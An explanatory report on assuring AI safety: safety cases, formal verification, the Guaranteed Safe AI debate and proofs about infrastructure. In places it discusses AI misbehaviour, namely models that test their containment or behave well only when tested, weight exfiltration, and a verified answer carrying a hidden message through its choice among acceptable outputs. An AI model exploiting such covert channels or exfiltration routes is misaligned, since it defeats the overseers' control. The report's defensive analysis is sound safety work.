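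A decision to release a model like Astra depends on whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws and whether its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A few well-documented successes establish that Astra can find and exploit such flaws. A long list of failed attacks is only partial evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, because that claim covers everything users might try. Behavioural testing is therefore much better at showing that a model needs safeguards than at showing that the safeguards work.

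Some industries handle this problem with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

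By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test this containment.

A safety case can combine proofs with tests. Suppose a company claims that a model in training can't send its own weights to an outside computer. Its safety case might need a proof that the network software blocks large uploads, tests of the hardware and an audit of staff access. If each of the three has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has at most a 3% chance of failing for one of those reasons. The proof can remove most of the risk from the network software, but the risks from the hardware and staff access remain. The calculation also leaves out any route nobody thought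 of, such as a person carrying out a disk.

Developers usually gather most of this evidence themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an attempt to involve outsiders, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are evaluating the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring under protocols that cover on-site access, conflicts of interest and publication. Outside assessment gives readers more reason to trust the evidence, but the assessors still have to generalise from the cases they examine.

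### A standard that includes proof

ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, treats proof as one method among several. Its first part divides methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a dataset and attach a level of confidence to the result. Formal methods prove a property over a stated set of inputs. Empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement, as when engineers drive a car on a test track and assess how it behaves. The second part covers formal methods in detail.

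In this report, statistical and empirical methods both count as behavioural testing, but the distinction between them is still useful. A field trial may reveal a problem that no dataset covered, while a statistical test can measure a known one. Formal methods can be included in a standard without being practical for a network as large as a chatbot's.

### Checking answers against written rules

Companies can apply proof to a chatbot's answers instead. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service, compare an answer with rules from a document such as an employee handbook.

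The process starts with translation. A language model turns the document into variables and logical rules, which staff can review and correct. Suppose the handbook allows parental leave for full-time employees with at least 12 months' service, and for nobody else. The rule becomes:

eligible ⇔ (full_time ∧ months ≥ 12)

An employee writes, "I'm full time and started eight months ago. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot says yes. A language model translates the exchange into full_time = true, months = 8 and eligible = true. A solver then finds that these statements contradict the rule, which requires at least 12 months of employment.

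The solver's logic is exact, but its input may be wrong. If the translation gives months = 18, the solver will correctly prove that the wrong answer follows from the rule. The direction of the implication also matters. If the translation had kept only "full-time employees with 12 months' service are eligible", the solver could neither prove nor refute the chatbot's answer, because that rule does not determine whether anyone else is eligible.

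Amazon advertises verification accuracy of up to 99%, a figure that covers the whole process, including the translation. Amazon researchers reported in 2025 that their method exceeded 99% soundness, meaning that it almost never passed an invalid statement as valid. They achieved this partly by translating the same text several times and checking that the translations agreed.

Soundness here is a measured rate, whereas a strictly sound verifier never approves an invalid answer. A checker that passes 1% of invalid answers will approve 100 out of every 10,000 such answers. The rate also doesn't measure how many correct answers the checker fails to confirm, so a checker that approved almost nothing could have excellent soundness and be useless. If the handbook is out of date, an answer can follow from its rules and still mislead the employee.

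### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using proof for far more than checking a system's answers. They argue that the developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

Their case for proof starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. A dangerous system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This example is a stronger argument for better theory than for proof, since engineers also rely on material tests and generous safety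 margins.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check that the AI's outputs meet the specification. The AI can be a black box, because no output takes effect until it passes the verifier's check.

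In a hypothetical example, an AI manages a large battery on an electricity grid. The specification requires the battery to stay below 50 °C. According to the world model, charging at full power warms the battery by between 0.2 and 0.5 °C a minute. With the battery at 40 °C, the AI proposes charging for 15 minutes. The temperature can reach at most 47.5 °C, so the verifier approves the proposal. If the AI proposes 30 minutes, the temperature could reach 55 °C, so the verifier rejects the proposal, although the battery might reach only 46 °C.

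Real applications would be harder. Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on certainty, and they grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows a few of the levels.

| Component | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics |
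| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges assess safety | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: automated search for failures | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

Tests from randomly filled templates are at level 3 on the verifier scale. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can report after a finite time how much it has not yet covered. BEAVER's proven bounds on a language model's responses would arguably reach level 9, but only for one prompt at a time. Because BEAVER has no world model, the bounds cover the responses themselves, not their effects.

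The proposal has advantages even if the guarantees are imperfect. Regulators and the public could inspect and debate the specification. Two countries that distrust each other could both check the same proof. Developers could also reuse a world model and a specification for each new AI system, whereas they have to repeat evaluations every time.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who maintains a popular testing library, says he likes formal verification. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the three-part design moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

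Andrew Dickson makes the related objection that the sciences lack complete rules for the physical world, and that even with them, nobody could collect enough data about the world's starting state. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that its software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

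Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies to both critics. Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, agrees that a model is never a perfect copy of the world, but argues that it only needs to be a sound overapproximation, which means that whatever happens in reality lies within the range the model allows. The battery model gives a range of 0.2 to 0.5 °C a minute rather than an exact rate, so it doesn't need the position of every atom in the battery.

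This answers Dickson's demand for complete data but leaves open whether anyone can find a range that is both sound and narrow enough to be useful. A cautious engineer could allow for warming of up to 20 °C a minute. That model would be much safer to rely on, but the verifier would reject any charge of 30 seconds or more. A commenter on Ammann's post, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Neither side gives a worked example at the scale in dispute.

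Dalrymple and colleagues offer two further arguments that good world models are possible. First, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but making an assumption explicit doesn't make it more accurate. Second, an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it approves. The attacker's knowledge might also be stored in a network's weights, where no human expert could audit it.

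### Probability bounds and short horizons

Dickson takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann answers that a proof can also establish a limit, such as a chance of at most 1% that a temperature exceeds its maximum. The uncertainty about the world model can go into the bound as well. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, then the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

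(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, although the proof is equally valid in both cases.

If engineers estimate ε by watching the system, they are relying on statistical testing, and showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 independent steps without an error. The estimate also assumes that the observed steps resemble those the AI will choose. An AI that searches hard for actions the verifier will approve may find the ones where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, where a measure of harm that works in normal conditions can fail once a system optimises against it.

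Ammann accepts that proofs may cover only short periods but argues that such proofs can be enough. One design pairs an advanced AI controller with a simple, trusted one. The verifier checks only that, over the next couple of steps, the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the check fails, the trusted controller takes over. For the battery, the trusted controller might just stop charging. The design works only where such a fallback exists, and it is hard to say what the fallback would be for an AI running a company's negotiations.

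She also proposes runtime monitoring, which compares events with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds objects in a comment that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it is unfair to the design, because the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate and monitoring tests that assumption. Monitoring helps only with errors that develop slowly enough to catch, such as a battery warming at 0.7 °C a minute.

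Even a verified answer could carry a hidden message. If 1,024 answers meet the specification, an AI's choice among them can convey ten bits of information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so that the AI can only supply it or decline. That limits the message to one bit, but few useful tasks have exactly one acceptable answer. A looser requirement would cap the number of bits.

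### The DNA example

The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both worked on the 2024 paper, had proposed proving that such machines can't make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is harmless to people, which he said would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Ammann thinks a conservative check could avoid modelling most of the biology by refusing any virus whose proteins might let it into a human cell, without predicting how ill anyone would become. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The scientific problem is smaller than simulating the whole body, but it is still too hard today. Ammann acknowledges the same about the wider scheme she builds on the check. The check also covers only infection, and a sequence can be dangerous in other ways.

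Another comment, evidently by Omohundro, describes a much simpler version. A biosafety board would write a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. Hatfield-Dodds's objection doesn't apply here, because the proof contains no biology. This version depends instead on the board's judgement and on tamper-proof hardware.

Dickson raises the hardware problem too. A proof describes a design, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches it. Ammann points to cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular device, but agrees that these need trustworthy hardware. A user of a service on a distant server would have to trust the same kind of evidence without seeing the machine.

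### How much the approach would cover

The two sides agree on several points. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the weights of even a small language model are far too complex to verify. Ammann largely accepts this, but replies that the verifier examines the AI's proposals, not its weights. She also doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. She thinks it suits electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that science already describes well.

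Critics reply that this leaves out much of what makes AI useful or dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds complains in a comment that advocates describe narrow, well-understood systems when they discuss feasibility, but the most dangerous AI when they argue that the work is important. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work could go through such a verifier, and Ammann's post gives no figure. Her best answer is that many narrow applications could add up, especially if they protected water supplies and power grids from attack.

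Competition is also a problem. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a short program loop can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent, by asking it for the next action and carrying that out automatically. A verifier can stop this only in systems that the verifier's owners control. Omohundro concedes in a comment that even small models on phones may become powerful enough to cause harm, and concludes that the infrastructure they could attack needs its own proofs.

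In the 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international group of researchers set out shared priorities and took the view that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. Advocates and critics of guaranteed safe AI can both accept this view, because what they disagree about is what research could change.

### Proving the software around the model

Verifying infrastructure has wider support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks areas of work, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Formal verification of security properties came ninth for importance and didn't make the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, as one co-author helped found a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents and could benefit from this recommendation.

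Their reasoning is that people will not be able to watch more than a small part of what fast and numerous AI agents do. A proof about the surrounding system would hold whatever the agents attempted, within its assumptions. The proposed projects include:

- network equipment that can't send out more than a set amount of data
- isolation between agents that share a computer
- logs with a proof that no entry is missing or altered
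- a check that an AI's rewrite of a program behaves like the original

The first project shows why infrastructure is a better target for proof than a chatbot's advice. "No more than one gigabyte a day may leave this building's network" is a complete specification, because a program can count bytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so sending it out at that limit would take nearly three years. The proof requires no theory of the model's goals. It does not cover someone carrying the model out on a disk, and leaking a gigabyte of well-chosen secrets could still do great damage.

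Keystone, the project to verify software that serves language models, has a similar appeal. Donaldson points out that this software has an unusually clean specification, since it should compute the function that the model's weights define. The specification will also have to state how much rounding error is acceptable.

Proofs about infrastructure also have to be maintained as the code constantly changes. Amazon runs a formally verified system that controls who can access what in its cloud. Donaldson reports that its engineers found the proofs increasingly brittle as the code grew, enough to delay deployments. He expects AI to help repair such proofs.

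Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds Keystone. Dalrymple worked at ARIA when the 2024 paper appeared. In early 2025, Ammann described the programme as funding a formal language for world models that could express several kinds of uncertainty. In May 2026, the programme invited proposals on cybersecurity. Teams must use AI to build security-critical software that is ready for real use and has machine-checked proofs of its main properties. The call's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". These projects can succeed without a model of human bodies or economies, so they avoid most of the objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. For the same reason, their success would not show that the larger proposal works.

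### What would change minds

The machine-checked proofs of 2026 settle only part of this dispute. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving theorems, but doubted that it would help in time with the earlier steps of building the world model and writing the specification. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up both steps by drafting parts of a model and finding cases that the human experts missed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 does not show whether AI can help with these steps, because mathematicians had stated the problem exactly long before.

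In a fairer test, AI systems and engineers would build a world model of, say, a chemical plant and state the range of every important quantity. They would then compare those ranges with measurements they had never seen before. If the measurements kept falling outside the ranges, or if the ranges were too wide to permit normal operation, Dickson's doubts would look justified. Narrow ranges that held up across several plants would be strong evidence against those doubts.

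In his comment, Hatfield-Dodds asks for a demonstration project and admits he might lose his bet. A supporter replied that the 2024 paper was then less than a year old and that nobody had promised results so soon. That excuse is weaker at the end of 2026. In a convincing demonstration, a verifier would check a capable AI's actions on a real physical system. The team running it would publish the specification and the claimed failure rate in advance, reward outsiders for getting a harmful action approved, and report how many useful actions the verifier refused. If many independent attacks all failed, that would support the claimed rate against attacks of that kind, and a single success could show which assumption was wrong.
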